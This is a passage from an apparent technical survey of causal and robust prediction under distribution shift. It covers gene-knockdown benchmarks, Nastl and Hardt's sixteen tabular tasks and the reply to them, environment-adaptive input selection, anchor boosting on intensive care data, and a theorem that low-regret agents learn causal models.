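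Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, also predicted one gene's activity from that of nine others. They trained on cells without a targeted knockdown and on ten environments, each with a knockdown of one of these ten genes. They chose 50 test environments, in each of which the experimenters had knocked down a gene outside these ten. Their method, DRIG, had a lower worst-case error than anchor regression, and group DRO did worse than both. They attribute DRIG's advantage to its use of changes in the variability of gene activity, which anchor regression ignores.

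Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, repeated this test with different numbers of training knockdowns, using about 5,000 cells in total each time. They also tested their own method, a penalty that can work without any knockdowns. The table gives the highest mean squared error across the 50 test environments, averaged over 20 random draws of the training data.

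| Training knockdowns | Pooled least squares | Anchor regression | DRIG | New penalty | DRIG with new penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.113 | – | – | 0.741 | – |
| 1 | 1.113 | 1.042 | 0.993 | 0.731 | 0.721 |
| 3 | 1.033 | 0.875 | 0.776 | 0.730 | 0.678 |
| 5 | 0.939 | 0.784 | 0.705 | 0.731 | 0.671 |
| 10 | 0.821 | 0.755 | 0.688 | 0.729 | 0.677 |

DRIG reduces the worst-case error by about 11% compared with least squares when there is one training knockdown, and by 25% when there are five. The larger reduction fits the theory, since DRIG can only protect against kinds of change that its training environments contain. The advantage shrinks to 16% with ten knockdowns, largely because least squares also benefits from the more varied data.

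The new penalty assumes that the outcome is a function of its causes plus noise that is independent of that function's value. If so, the average squared error of the causal predictor is the same whether its prediction is high or low. The method penalises predictors whose error varies with the prediction, so it does not need to compare environments.

The causal predictor is not always the only one that meets that condition. In the example with C, Y and E, all the noise is normally distributed, so the error of (C + E)/2 is independent of its prediction. The penalty for this predictor is therefore zero and does not favor dropping E. Yang and colleagues prove that their method recovers the causal function under a further condition, which generally cannot be tested.

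Their simulations used noise that was not normally distributed and two inputs, one a cause of the outcome and the other an effect of it. Least squares had an error of 2.86 in training and 13.86 after they reversed and strengthened the link between the outcome and its effect. With a heavy penalty, the error was about 4.0 in both cases, as it is for the true causal function.

In a harder simulation, a neural network received the sum and the difference of a cause and an effect as its two inputs. With ordinary training, its error was 0.50 without a shift and 5.01 in the worst of three shifted environments. The best penalty weight reduced the worst error to 2.30, while the causal function would have had an error of about 1. Even with the right assumptions and 2,000 training examples, the network achieved only part of the improvement that is possible in theory.

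The figures for the gene data are probably too favourable to the robust methods. Yang and colleagues chose each method's settings by its results in the test environments, so the table shows the best each method could have done. They also tested the methods in the 50 environments where least squares, fitted only to cells without a knockdown, had its largest errors. Berarducci and colleagues did not select difficult environments, and in most of theirs least squares did slightly better than causal regularisation. Together, the two studies suggest that robust methods are slightly less accurate than least squares under most knockdowns and considerably more accurate under a few.

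These results are not evidence that the methods found the causes of the outcome. Kostin and colleagues ran invariant causal prediction on the same kind of data, and it rejected every set of inputs, including the empty one. They attribute this to hidden confounding by the many unmeasured genes, and possibly to nonlinear effects. Knocking down an unmeasured gene may also affect the outcome gene directly, which can change the relation between the outcome and the nine measured genes. Even a predictor built on the true causes among those nine may then become less accurate.

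## Causal features tested on naturally shifting social and health data

In the light tunnel, researchers know the causes and choose the shift. They know less about the causes of diabetes or unemployment, but medical and social research gives a fair idea of which variables are causes. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, relied on such research to test causal predictors on 16 tasks with natural shifts. The causal predictor did not do better in a new environment than the all-features predictor on any of the tasks.

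### Sixteen tasks and their inputs

Fourteen of the 16 tasks come from TableShift, a benchmark for tabular data that Josh Gardner and colleagues published in 2023. Tabular data have one row per case and one column per variable. The table shows six of the tasks. The counts of arguably causal inputs include the causal ones.

| Outcome | Training environments | Test environment | All inputs | Causal | Arguably causal |
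|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | White respondents | Other racial groups | 25 | 4 | 17 |
| Income of at least $56,000 | Other US census divisions | New England | 23 | 4 | 15 |
| Voting in a presidential election | Other US regions | The South | 54 | 8 | 36 |
| Unemployment | People with a high school diploma | People without one | 26 | 11 | 21 |
| Household income at least three times the poverty line | US citizens | Non-citizens | 54 | 15 | 43 |
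| Death in hospital after intensive care | Patients with other insurance | Medicare patients | 7,491 | 5 | 1,445 |

Nastl and Hardt sorted the inputs by consulting published research, government sources and a medical practitioner. They called an input causal only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and the reverse is hard to argue for. The arguably causal set also includes inputs that plausibly affect the outcome, and inputs that affect it but may also be affected by it. An input is anti-causal if the outcome almost certainly affects it and the reverse is hard to argue for.

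The diabetes task uses about 1.4 million survey responses. Its four causal inputs are education, sex, marital status and whether the person has ever smoked at least 100 cigarettes. Body mass index is only arguably causal, because obesity raises the risk of diabetes but insulin treatment can also lead to weight gain. Diet, exercise and income are also only arguably causal, since people with diabetes may change their habits or lose income. High blood pressure, high cholesterol, heart disease and stroke are anti-causal, because diabetes makes them more likely. Health insurance is also anti-causal, since the cost of treatment encourages people to get it. The remaining inputs, the state and the survey year, fall into none of these groups.

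### Results with all inputs and with causes only

For each set of inputs, Nastl and Hardt trained 12 kinds of model, including boosted trees and neural networks. They used 23 kinds when a task had several training environments, because some methods need to compare environments. They tried 50 settings for each kind and chose among them by accuracy on held-out data from the training environments. The main results come from about 42,000 trained models.

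In all 16 tasks, the predictor using all features had the highest accuracy, up to error bars, both in distribution and out of distribution. Predictors using the arguably causal features did at least as well as those using only the causal features. In seven tasks, the causal predictor did little more than predict the most common answer for everyone.

Whichever inputs they used, the best diabetes models were right for roughly 87% to 88% of white respondents and 82% to 84% of the others. Always predicting "no diabetes" is 4.7 percentage points less accurate in the second group because the disease is more common there, and the trained models lost about as much. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy among people with the disease and among people without it, stayed below 60% for all of them, while a constant answer gets 50%. None of these models was good at recognising diabetes, so the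 task provides little evidence about whether good predictors remain good after a shift.

Accuracy differs much more between the sets of inputs on the income task. Its causal inputs are age, sex, race and place of birth. Education, occupation and working hours are only arguably causal, since a person's income can influence all three. The predictors, including one that always gives the same answer, had accuracies from roughly 70% to a little over 80% in the training divisions, and from roughly 60% to 80% in New England. The predictor that used all features was the most accurate in both cases.

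In seven tasks, the causal predictor also lost significantly more accuracy than the all-features predictor when moved to a new environment. It lost less only when predicting deaths in hospital, because it predicted the most common outcome for everyone.

The arguably causal set makes for a fairer comparison, since the narrow causal set leaves out obvious influences such as occupation. In 15 of the 16 tasks, the loss of accuracy with the arguably causal set was indistinguishable from the loss with all features. So restricting a model to plausible causes did not make it noticeably more fragile, but it did not make it more robust either.

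Nastl and Hardt expected to have misclassified some inputs, so they also tried removing causal inputs one at a time and adding other inputs to the arguably causal set one at a time. In 14 tasks, they also tried 500 random subsets. Hardly any of these sets beat the full set of inputs in the new environment. The exception was in ASSISTments, a task to predict whether a student will answer a question correctly in an online learning tool. Models did better at new schools without the input that records which skill the question tests, such as rounding. The skill is surely a cause of the answer, but the mix of skills differs a lot between the training and test schools, so a model may have learned little about the skills that matter at the test schools.

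### Effects of the outcome, and causal methods

Five tasks had inputs that Nastl and Hardt considered anti-causal. Models using only these inputs did no better in distribution than a constant prediction, and in two tasks they did extremely badly out of distribution. Yet adding these inputs to the causal or arguably causal ones improved out-of-distribution accuracy in all five tasks.

Nastl and Hardt call this astounding, but part of the explanation may be that accuracy is a coarse measure. Suppose 10% of people have a disease, and each of two signs is four times as common among the ill as among the healthy, independently of the other. Someone with one sign has a 31% chance of being ill, so the best guess is still "healthy", and a model that uses only this sign is no more accurate than a constant answer. Someone with both signs has a 64% chance, so the best guess becomes "ill". An input can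 therefore add no accuracy alone but improve it in combination with others. It remains useful in a new environment as long as its relation to the outcome doesn't change too much, as with the blood marker E in the earlier example when a stays near 1.

Eight tasks had enough training environments to test five methods designed to find stable relations, including invariant risk minimisation and risk extrapolation. None of the five ever outperformed a standard model with the arguably causal inputs. Their accuracy mostly fell between that of standard models with the causal inputs and those with the arguably causal inputs. Either these methods found something close to the experts' selection of inputs, or they were just weak predictors whose accuracy happened to fall in that range.

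Algorithms that look for causes directly usually found none. Invariant causal prediction could be run on six tasks. In four it rejected every set of inputs, and in a fifth it reported no causes. In the sixth, predicting unemployment, it reported two inputs as causes. One was whether the person had worked in the previous week, which is surely an effect of being unemployed. Two older algorithms that infer a causal graph from conditional independences reported high blood pressure as a cause of diabetes.

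The four rejections suggest that the outcome's mechanism varied across the training environments or that hidden variables interfered. With samples this large, though, the test can also reject a set because of differences too small to matter for prediction.

### The reply of 2025

Machlanski and colleagues argued that the result is weak evidence against causal theory, because some inputs labelled causal lacked the stable relation to the outcome expected of causes. They examined income, voting and public health insurance, the three tasks where the causal and all-features predictors differed most in accuracy. Nastl and Hardt had published a concept-shift score for each input, which measures how much its relation to the outcome differed between environments. Several inputs on the causal lists had high scores: race and place of birth in the income task, and age, vision difficulties and cognitive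 difficulties in the insurance task. Many non-causal inputs had scores near zero. An all-features predictor could use these stable inputs, so its higher accuracy is unsurprising.

They infer that Nastl and Hardt either mislabelled some inputs or missed confounders. Scoring one input at a time can't establish this, because the invariance result concerns the outcome given all its direct causes together. Suppose education and age each raise income by the same amounts everywhere, but people are older in New England. People with a given education will then earn more there on average, so the relation between education and income will appear to differ. In the insurance task, the environments are people with and without a disability. Difficulties with vision and cognition are disabilities, so these inputs barely vary in one of the two groups, and a high score for them is hard to interpret.

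Machlanski and colleagues also object that the study did not check whether inputs were stable before calling them causal. Nastl and Hardt did calculate the scores only after choosing the inputs and running the experiments. But checking stability in the test environment requires outcomes from that environment, which nobody has before using a model there. Nastl and Hardt could have compared the training environments with one another in the tasks that had several, and the failures of invariant causal prediction suggest that few sets of inputs would have passed.

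Their simulation is the regression from the earlier discussion of benchmarks, in which the causal predictor predicts better once the link between the non-causal inputs and the outcome changes sign. But the same equation would also describe a true cause whose effect had changed sign, so the simulation shows that unstable inputs harm prediction, whether or not they are causal. It can't show how often relations reverse in surveys and hospital records.

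Nastl and Hardt found similar results in their own simulations. They shifted the outcome, a cause, an effect, a spuriously related input, or one of several confounders, varying the strength of the shift from 0 to 10. The all-features predictor was the most accurate except under strong shifts that affected only the effects of the outcome, where the causal predictor was more accurate.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Nastl and Hardt write that their findings "don't contradict the theory" and that tabular data of this kind are unlikely to satisfy its assumptions. The minimax theorem also guarantees the lowest worst-case risk, while each task has only one test environment, which may be far from the worst. But people choose a predictor for the environments they will actually meet. The findings held in all sixteen tasks, which is good evidence that a list of likely causes is a poor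 guide to choosing a predictor in data like these. Nastl and Hardt conclude that advocates of causal prediction must now produce real datasets on which it works, and the reply doesn't include one.

### Which kind of shift dominates

Whether causal features help depends on what changes between environments. Under covariate shift, dropping inputs does not help a flexible model with enough data. Nastl and Hardt suggest that this may explain their results. They observe that if the environments are reweighted versions of one another, the best classifier for one is the best for all. This holds as long as the weights depend only on the inputs.

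Other evidence suggests that pure covariate shift is not the norm. In the 2023 study that produced WhyShift, a collection of natural shifts in five tabular datasets, Jiashuo Liu and others found that changes in P(Y | X) were the most common kind. On TableShift, Gardner and colleagues found that the loss of accuracy was closely related to how much the frequency of the outcome changed. These findings are compatible, because a change in the outcome's frequency normally changes P(Y | X) too.

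Nastl and Hardt scored all three kinds of shift in their 16 tasks. The concept-shift scores range from 0.01 for lead poisoning in children to 47 billion for the length of intensive care stays, and the covariate-shift scores range from 1.3 to 64 billion. They used a different measure for each kind of shift, so the scores can't be compared to determine which kind dominates within a task. The highest scores come from the two tasks with 7,491 inputs, and may reflect the number and scale of the inputs as much as the size of the shift.

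A causal predictor offers no protection when a change in the outcome's own mechanism changes P(Y | X). Nastl and Hardt think social scientists would expect such changes, and cite research in which smaller classes improved learning in Tennessee but much less in California. P(Y | X) can also change while every causal effect stays the same.

### When some causes are missing

The data for the diabetes task contain neither age nor family history, both well-known risk factors. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, argue that gaps like this can explain why causal predictors disappoint. Let C be the observed causes and H the unobserved ones. In environment e, the outcome given the observed causes follows

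Pₑ(Y | C) = Σₕ P(Y | C, H = h) × Pₑ(H = h | C).

The mechanism, P(Y | C, H), is the same everywhere, but the second factor, P(H | C), can differ between regions. If one region has an older population than another, people with the same education and smoking history will have different rates of diabetes in the two regions, and a predictor trained in one region on only those two causes will be wrong in the other.

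Inputs that are not causes can then make up for the missing information. High blood pressure, for instance, becomes more common with age, so it gives a model some information about a respondent's age. When Nastl and Hardt removed non-causal inputs one at a time, some removals clearly reduced accuracy in the new environment. In the income task, the inputs that mattered included marital status and insurance through an employer, which they think reflect a person's economic and social situation. In the sepsis task, the input that mattered was the hospital, probably because hospitals serve populations with different risks. These results fit the missing-causes account but do not test it directly.

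Zuo and Wang's main example has one observed cause C, one hidden cause H and a stand-in X:

Y := H + C + N₁, X := H − C + N₂,

where C, H and the noise terms are independent standard normal variables. With C alone, the best prediction of Y is C itself. With both inputs it is (3C + X)/2, since X + C equals H plus noise and so reveals something about H. The table gives the mean squared errors of these two predictors after various changes.

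| Change | C only | C and X |
|---|---|---|
| None (training) | 2 | 1.5 |
| Average of H rises by 2 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Average of X rises by 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Noise of variance 4 added to H | 6 | 2.5 |
| Noise of variance 4 added to X | 2 | 2.5 |

When the hidden cause H shifts, the causal predictor's error triples even though Y's mechanism has not changed, and the predictor that includes the stand-in is much more accurate. The causal predictor is more accurate when something disturbs the stand-in, such as a new way of recording it. If the average of H varies among the training environments, no set of inputs is invariant, so invariant causal prediction has none to select.

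Imprecise records have a similar effect, because a badly measured cause is partly missing from the data. Machlanski and colleagues mention noisy measurement as another reason why causal inputs may predict poorly. Suppose C has variance 1 and a survey records it with an error of variance 1. The best slope on the recorded value is then half the true slope. In an environment where C has variance 4 and the error is unchanged, the best slope is 80% of the true slope, so even the relation between a recorded cause and the outcome can change between environments.

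### Choosing inputs for each environment

If the best inputs depend on the shift, a model could try to detect the shift and choose accordingly. Zuo and Wang's method, environment-adaptive covariate selection, does this without any outcomes from the new environment:

1. Fit one predictor for each candidate set of inputs, using the pooled training data.
2. Summarise the inputs of each training environment, for example by their averages, standard deviations and correlations, and record how large each predictor's error was there.
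3. Train a selector that takes such a summary and picks the predictor, or a weighted average of predictors, with the lowest expected error.
4. In a new environment, calculate the summary from the unlabelled inputs and let the selector choose.

In the example, extra noise in X increases its standard deviation and weakens its correlation with C. If some training environments had such noise, the selector can learn to drop X when this pattern appears. Users don't need to know which inputs are causes, but those who do can require the selector to keep them.

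Zuo and Wang prove that, with enough environments and enough data from each, the selector does nearly as well as the best selector of its type. The proof still makes an i.i.d. assumption at the level of environments, because it treats the training and test environments as independent draws from one distribution. The guarantee therefore does not cover a new environment with a kind of disturbance that this distribution does not contain.

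One case in the table above cannot be solved by any such method. Adding noise of variance 4 to H changes the distribution of the unlabelled inputs, C and X, in exactly the same way as adding it to X, but the better predictor differs. The same problem arises with the two shifts in averages. Choosing the right predictor requires outcomes from the new environment or knowledge of what changed there.

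Zuo and Wang tried the method on two real datasets. The first contains 17,379 hourly records of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. Its inputs are four weather variables, and each of its 730 days is an environment. The second is census data on income, with 51 environments, one for each state or territory. They compared the method with others that use one predictor in every environment, and with a more flexible one that lets every coefficient vary with the summary. The table gives the mean squared errors in held-out environments.

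| Method | Bicycle rentals | Log income |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares with all inputs | 35.08 | 0.6165 |
| Anchor regression | 35.10 | 0.6153 |
| Invariant causal prediction | 47.44 | – |
| Choosing inputs by environment | 33.78 | 0.6140 |
| Adjusting every coefficient by environment | 30.37 | 0.6134 |

Choosing inputs by environment reduced the error of least squares by about 4% for bicycle rentals. For income, it reduced the error by less than half a percent, which is small compared with the variation between groups of states. Invariant causal prediction selected no inputs for the rentals and predicted the average every time. Neither comparison includes a predictor built on causes that experts chose, so the results are evidence about whether adapting to the environment helps, but only indirect evidence about why causal predictors failed in the 16 tasks.

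The more flexible method did better still on bicycle rentals, where it had only four inputs to adjust and hundreds of days to learn from. Elsewhere, its flexibility can increase error. In simulations with eight irrelevant inputs, its error was 3.02, compared with 2.15 for choosing inputs. On the income data, Zuo and Wang also replaced the learned summary of each state with a fixed one. The flexible method's error then almost doubled to 1.18, mainly because of Alaska, whose summary was far outside the range of the training states. The method's error on Alaska was 24.11, compared with 0.89 for choosing inputs and 0.78 for ordinary least squares.

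## Intensive care data and the value of a few local examples

Unlabelled inputs do not always show which predictor will work in a new environment, so a hospital that adopts an outside model may need outcomes from some of its own patients. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2026) uses data on about 400,000 intensive care patients to measure how many patients' outcomes a hospital needs and whether a causal method reduces that number.

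### Nine databases on three continents

The largest of the nine databases, eICU, covers 188,257 stays at 207 American hospitals. Two others cover one Boston hospital before and after it replaced its record system in 2008. The rest come from the Chicago area, Amsterdam, Salzburg, Switzerland and China. One of the two Chinese databases, PICdb, comes from a children's hospital, and the other, from a hospital in Zigong, includes only patients with a suspected infection.

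The models had four tasks. Two were to predict whether a patient would develop circulatory failure within 8 hours or acute kidney injury within 48 hours. The other two were to predict blood levels of lactate 4 hours ahead and creatinine 24 hours ahead. High lactate is a sign of circulatory failure, and high creatinine of failing kidneys. Each task had 100 to 200 inputs, which summarised the patient's recent measurements and treatments.

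Treatment habits differ between the databases. Vasopressors, for example, raise blood pressure everywhere, but how strongly their use predicts death depends on which patients receive them. Event rates also differ. In the circulatory failure task, the event followed 17.8% of eICU observations and 1.2% of PICdb observations.

For each of six core databases, Londschien and colleagues trained models on the other five and tested them on the one left out. Before the experiments, they picked out the Chicago, PICdb and Zigong data as the most dissimilar. They used these three only to test models trained on all six core databases.

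### Anchor boosting

Anchor regression penalises a linear model if its average residual differs between environments, which here are the databases. Londschien and colleagues extended it to boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left. In their version, anchor boosting, the next tree instead aims at

residual + (γ − 1) × average residual in the same database.

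Suppose γ = 4, the current prediction for a patient is 0.2 too low, and predictions for that patient's database are 0.1 too high on average. The next tree's target for this patient is then 0.2 − 3 × 0.1 = −0.1. This lowers a prediction that was already too low, because predictions across the database are too high on average. After the tree divides the patients into groups, the method finds the correction for each group that minimises the penalised error and adds a tenth of it to the prediction.

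The robustness theorem for anchor regression covers linear models and does not extend to trees. Trees do have one practical advantage under shift, because their predictions stay constant outside the range of the training data, while a linear model's can grow without limit.

In the creatinine task, anchor boosting reduced the squared error by about 1% for eICU, the older Boston data, the Swiss data and the Chicago data, and by about 3% for PICdb. The linear version reduced it by 1% to 3% for Salzburg, Zigong and PICdb. These gains are for favourable values of γ, and some databases showed no clear gain.

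### What a gain of 1% is worth

To judge whether such gains matter, Londschien and colleagues measured the value of the outside data as the number of local patients a model trained only on local data would need to reach the same error. Anchor boosting roughly doubled this number for the older Boston database, and linear anchor regression did the same for eICU, Salzburg and Zigong.

A small reduction in error can match the effect of adding many patients, because each new patient helps less as data accumulate. Suppose a local model trained on n patients has a squared error of 0.1 + 4/n. The error is 0.102 with 2,000 patients and 0.101 with 4,000, so reducing it by about 1% takes 2,000 more patients. With 50 patients the error is 0.18, and reducing it by 3% takes only about four more.

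PICdb had the largest reduction in error, but the gain was small when expressed as a number of local patients, because fewer than 100 of them were enough to match the outside model. Children normally have less creatinine in their blood than adults, so a model trained mostly on adults starts at a disadvantage.

Because anchor regression protects against shifts stronger than those in training, its gains should be larger for dissimilar databases. The number of local patients a locally trained model needs to match the outside model is a better measure of dissimilarity than error alone, since some patients are harder to predict even for a model trained locally. By this measure, the gains did tend to be larger for more dissimilar databases. The pattern is clearer when gains are measured in squared error than in numbers of patients, as PICdb shows.

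### Choosing the penalty and the anchor

The obvious way for a hospital without local outcomes to choose γ is to leave out one training database at a time and pick the value with the lowest average error on the databases left out. This usually gave a value between 1 and 4, which Londschien and colleagues consider reasonable for the core databases but too small for the three dissimilar ones. Differences among general adult units are a poor guide to how different a children's hospital will be.

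Choosing γ by the worst error instead of the average is no better, because the worst error may come from the database with the least predictable patients. Users also can't set γ from the expected strength of shift alone. In the linear models, increasing the ordinary penalty on large coefficients tenfold lowered the best γ about tenfold, and the researchers know of no explanation.

In theory, the anchor must also be unaffected by the other variables. The researchers deliberately broke this rule by using diagnosis codes, which hospitals usually assign at the end of a stay and so depend on how the patient fared. In the lactate task, the penalty still improved predictions for some databases. It also helped for some databases when the anchor was the patient's identity, or the database combined with details such as the ward and the type of admission.

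Londschien and colleagues conclude that the method tolerates some violations of its assumptions, which is reassuring for users who lack a clean anchor. But if such different anchors all help, part of the benefit may come from something other than the protection the theory describes, and the experiment doesn't separate these two sources.

### Using, refitting or ignoring the outside model

Once a hospital has outcomes for some of its own patients, it can refit the outside model. For linear models, Londschien and colleagues choose coefficients b that minimise

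local squared error + α × (squared distance between b and the outside coefficients).

With a single input, the refitted slope is a weighted average of the outside slope and the slope fitted to the local data alone. Suppose the outside slope is 1, the local slope is 2, and α = 100. If the squared local inputs sum to 100, the refitted slope is 1.5. With nine times as much local data it is 1.9, so the outside model has less influence as local data accumulate.

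For boosted trees, the method keeps the splits that define each group of patients and updates only the groups' predicted values, mixing each old value with one estimated from local data. A group without local patients keeps its old value. This takes less data than learning new splits, but it limits how far the model can adapt.

The researchers drew random samples of 25, 35, 50 and more local patients, 20 times for each size, and compared the outside model, the refitted model and a purely local one. Which did best depended on the amount of local data:

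- With very few local patients, the outside model was best left as it was, because refitting mostly added noise.
- With more, the refitted model was best.
- With enough local patients, a model trained on them alone was best, and the outside data no longer helped.

For eICU and four of the other core databases, the outside data were as useful as data from 1,500 to 15,000 local patients. They stopped helping once between 10,000 and 50,000 local patients were available. For PICdb, they were only as useful as data from about 100 local patients in the lactate and creatinine tasks.

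The 207 eICU hospitals contributed about 900 stays each on average. If a model trained on one hospital's patients improves with more data about as fast as a model trained on the whole database, most of these hospitals have too few patients and need outside data. Johnson, Pollard and Naumann (2018), in *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*, had already found that one model trained across eICU hospitals performed well at other hospitals, even compared with a model retrained on a hospital's own data.

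The benefit of local data also varied between centres in *Multicenter validation and updating of the ELDER-ICU model for severity assessment* (2026), a study of older intensive care patients. Further training on local data improved the model at most centres. Full retraining raised the AUC by 0.066 at a South Korean site and 0.076 at a Chinese one.

### Pooling more data

Another approach is to train a large model on enough outside data that it predicts well at new hospitals without a causal penalty. In *Towards Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series*, Burger, Sergeev and colleagues (2024) made it possible to use the nine databases together by converting intensive care records from different sources to a common format. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data for use in many tasks. In *A Foundation Model for Intensive Care*, Burger, Chopard and colleagues (2026) trained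 one on 650,000 stays with more than a billion measurements. It learned by predicting when events would occur in patients' records, and it outperformed conventional models, including at hospitals that had contributed no training data.

Londschien and colleagues report a square-root law, in which quadrupling the outside data improves performance about as much as doubling the local data. If a hospital's outside data are worth 2,000 local patients, making them worth 4,000 takes four times as much outside data, and making them worth 8,000 takes sixteen times as much. Quadrupling the present collection would require 2.6 million stays.

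If the same law holds for boosted trees, an anchor penalty that doubles the value of the outside data helps as much as quadrupling the amount of data. That would be a large gain from one extra term in the training objective, though only for some databases and only with a good choice of γ. At new hospitals, the foundation model performed as well as a model trained on several thousand local patients. The figures for anchor boosting were similar on most core databases.

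Pooling also helps hospitals that then train on their own data. *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (2025) describes a model trained first on pooled records and then on a separate database, where it predicted deaths better than models trained from scratch. The advantage was greatest with fewer than 5,000 local examples.

### How many local examples it takes to choose a predictor

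Refitting starts from one outside model, but incomplete causal knowledge often leaves several candidate sets of inputs, any of which might be invariant. Kostin and colleagues study how a small labelled sample from the new environment can help to choose among them. Each candidate is a linear regression fitted to the outside data with one set of inputs. Let Δ be the smallest difference in squared error, in the new environment, between the best candidate and any other. They prove that n local examples are enough to match the best of k candidates if, leaving out constants,

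Δ > log(k)/n.

The result also requires plenty of outside data, a limited change in the input distribution, and a best candidate close to the best possible linear predictor.

An example with two candidates shows why we divide by n. Suppose one predicts the average outcome correctly and the other is always 0.1 too high, so Δ = 0.01. If outcomes have a variance of 1, the average of n outcomes has a standard error of 1/√n, so we need about 100 outcomes, or 1/Δ, to tell which candidate is closer.

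With far fewer than 1/Δ examples, no algorithm can reliably benefit from having the two candidates. For every algorithm, there are environments where its error exceeds the better candidate's by at least Δ/8 with a probability that doesn't shrink to zero, even with unlimited outside data. Kostin and colleagues prove this only for two candidates. Whether a longer list really requires more examples is an open question.

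Simply picking the candidate with the lowest error on the local sample has a weaker guarantee, with √(log(k)/n) in place of log(k)/n. With 16 candidates and 100 examples, these terms are 0.17 and 0.03. Guaranteeing an error within 0.01 of the best candidate's would take about 28,000 examples instead of 280, again ignoring constants.

The theorem also applies only above a minimum local sample size, which grows roughly as d log d for d inputs. With 150 inputs, about the number in the intensive care tasks, the minimum is around 750 examples. A regression fitted only to local data needs about d/ε examples to come within ε of the best linear predictor, or 15,000 for ε = 0.01. Causal knowledge can therefore greatly reduce the number of local examples needed, but the guarantee does not cover a hospital with that many inputs and only a few dozen patients.

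### A case with numbers

Kostin and colleagues turn their skin cancer example into equations with two causes and two symptoms:

Y := X₁ + X₂ + N, X₃ := Y + N₃, X₄ := Y + N₄,

where X₁, X₂ and the noise terms are independent with variance 1. In the new population, t is added to the equations for X₁, X₂ and X₃, while the mechanism of X₄ stays the same. A predictor that uses all four inputs then has a squared error of 1/3 + t²/9. One that leaves out X₃ always has an error of 1/2, and one that uses only the causes has an error of 1.

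If someone knows the graph and which mechanisms shifted, but not by how much, the sensible options are to use all four inputs or all but X₃. The last column gives log(2)/Δ, a rough guide to how many local examples it takes to choose between them.

| Shift t | All inputs | Without X₃ | Difference Δ | log(2)/Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.5 | 0.167 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.444 | 0.5 | 0.056 | 12 |
| 1.2 | 0.493 | 0.5 | 0.007 | 104 |
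| 2 | 0.778 | 0.5 | 0.278 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1.333 | 0.5 | 0.833 | 0.8 |

The choice is hardest near t = 1.2, where the two predictors are almost equally good and a wrong choice worsens performance by only 0.007. The choice is easy under large shifts, where a wrong one would do the most harm.

Suppose that nobody knows the graph and that two training populations differ only in X₁. All eight sets of inputs that include X₁ then pass the test of invariant causal prediction, which returns only X₁, the input they share. X₁ is a true cause, but a predictor that uses it alone doesn't account for the change in X₂, so its error is 2 + t², or 11 when t = 3. Keeping all eight sets as candidates is better, because one of them is the set without X₃, and a few local outcomes can help to identify it.

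### The two-step procedure

To get the stronger guarantee, Kostin and colleagues divide the local sample into two halves and proceed as follows:

1. Fit an ordinary regression to the first half, and keep only the candidates whose predictions are close to those of this local model. If none are, use the local model.
2. On the second half, combine the remaining candidates into a weighted average that favours those with low error. Discard the candidates whose predictions are too far from this average, then repeat with the rest. When no more drop out, use the average. If every remaining candidate would drop out, use the one closest to the average.

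The first step ensures that using outside data never gives a much worse result than using local data alone. It can also shorten a long list of candidates considerably before the second step.

In simulations of the skin cancer example with only four local examples, the procedure did worse than the predictor without X₃ under moderate shifts, and the gap was larger when it had more candidates. With eight examples, the gap was much smaller. Under large shifts, the procedure approached the error of 1/2 with either sample size, even when the candidates were all 16 possible sets of inputs.

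The procedure needs a limit on what counts as "too far", and the theorem gives one only up to unknown constants. For their experiments on real data, Kostin and colleagues set the limits from an estimate of the noise in the local sample. This worked best in practice but may not satisfy the theorem's conditions. In the light tunnel, the procedure outperformed picking the candidate with the lowest local error when the local sample was larger. For the gene data, where no set of inputs had passed the invariance test, they used all 512 subsets of the nine genes as candidates. By the log(k)/n rule, choosing among 512 candidates takes nine times as many local examples as choosing between two.

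## Whether broadly trained models learn causes

Large language and multimodal models learn from text and images from many environments, without being given a causal graph. This breadth might make causal knowledge unnecessary, if the training data contain every kind of case the model will be used on, or it might produce causal knowledge, if a model can't do well in so many environments without learning how they work. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, proved a theorem that supports the second possibility, though under strong conditions.

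### Low regret under many interventions

In the theorem, an agent is anything that makes a decision based on observations, such as a doctor or an image classifier. A known utility function scores each decision given the state of the environment. The agent's regret is how far its expected utility falls below the best achievable in the same environment.

A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable, such as setting it to a constant, adding 2 to it, or swapping yes and no. A mixture applies one of several such interventions at random, with known probabilities. Suppose an agent is told which mixture applies, and its regret is at most δ under every mixture. Then, for almost every environment, its decisions are enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model of all the variables that influence the utility. When δ is small, the error in the model's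 probabilities grows in proportion to δ, and it is zero for an optimal agent. The reconstructed graph has no false arrows but may lack some weak ones.

Richens and Everitt also prove the converse. An agent with an approximately correct causal model can find low-regret decisions under these interventions, and its regret grows in proportion to the model's error. The converse is less surprising, because the agent can use the model to predict the result of each intervention and choose the decision with the best predicted outcome.

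### How decisions reveal a causal model

Richens and Everitt illustrate the proof with a doctor who decides whether to give a painkiller. Patients may have either of two diseases, X and Y, which nobody can observe directly. Suppose the painkiller is worth 2 to a patient with Y and −1 to a patient without Y, and giving nothing is worth 0. The doctor can't tell the patients apart, so they all get the same treatment.

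Now imagine an experimenter who can cause or cure either disease. Let p be the share of patients who have Y after the experimenter gives everyone X. The painkiller is then worth 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 on average. Next, the experimenter gives X to a share q of the patients and cures the rest of Y. The average value becomes

q(3p − 1) − (1 − q) = 3pq − 1,

which is positive when q is above 1/(3p). A doctor who always decides correctly will start giving the painkiller at exactly that point. If an observer sees the switch at q = 0.556, p must be 60%.

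Suppose the experimenter repeats the procedure but cures everyone of X, and the doctor's decision switches at q = 0.833. Then 40% have Y, so X causes Y and raises its probability from 40% to 60%. If the experimenter leaves X alone and the decision switches at q = 0.741, then 45% of patients normally have Y, so a quarter must have X. The observer has worked out the causal arrow and all the probabilities from the doctor's decisions alone.

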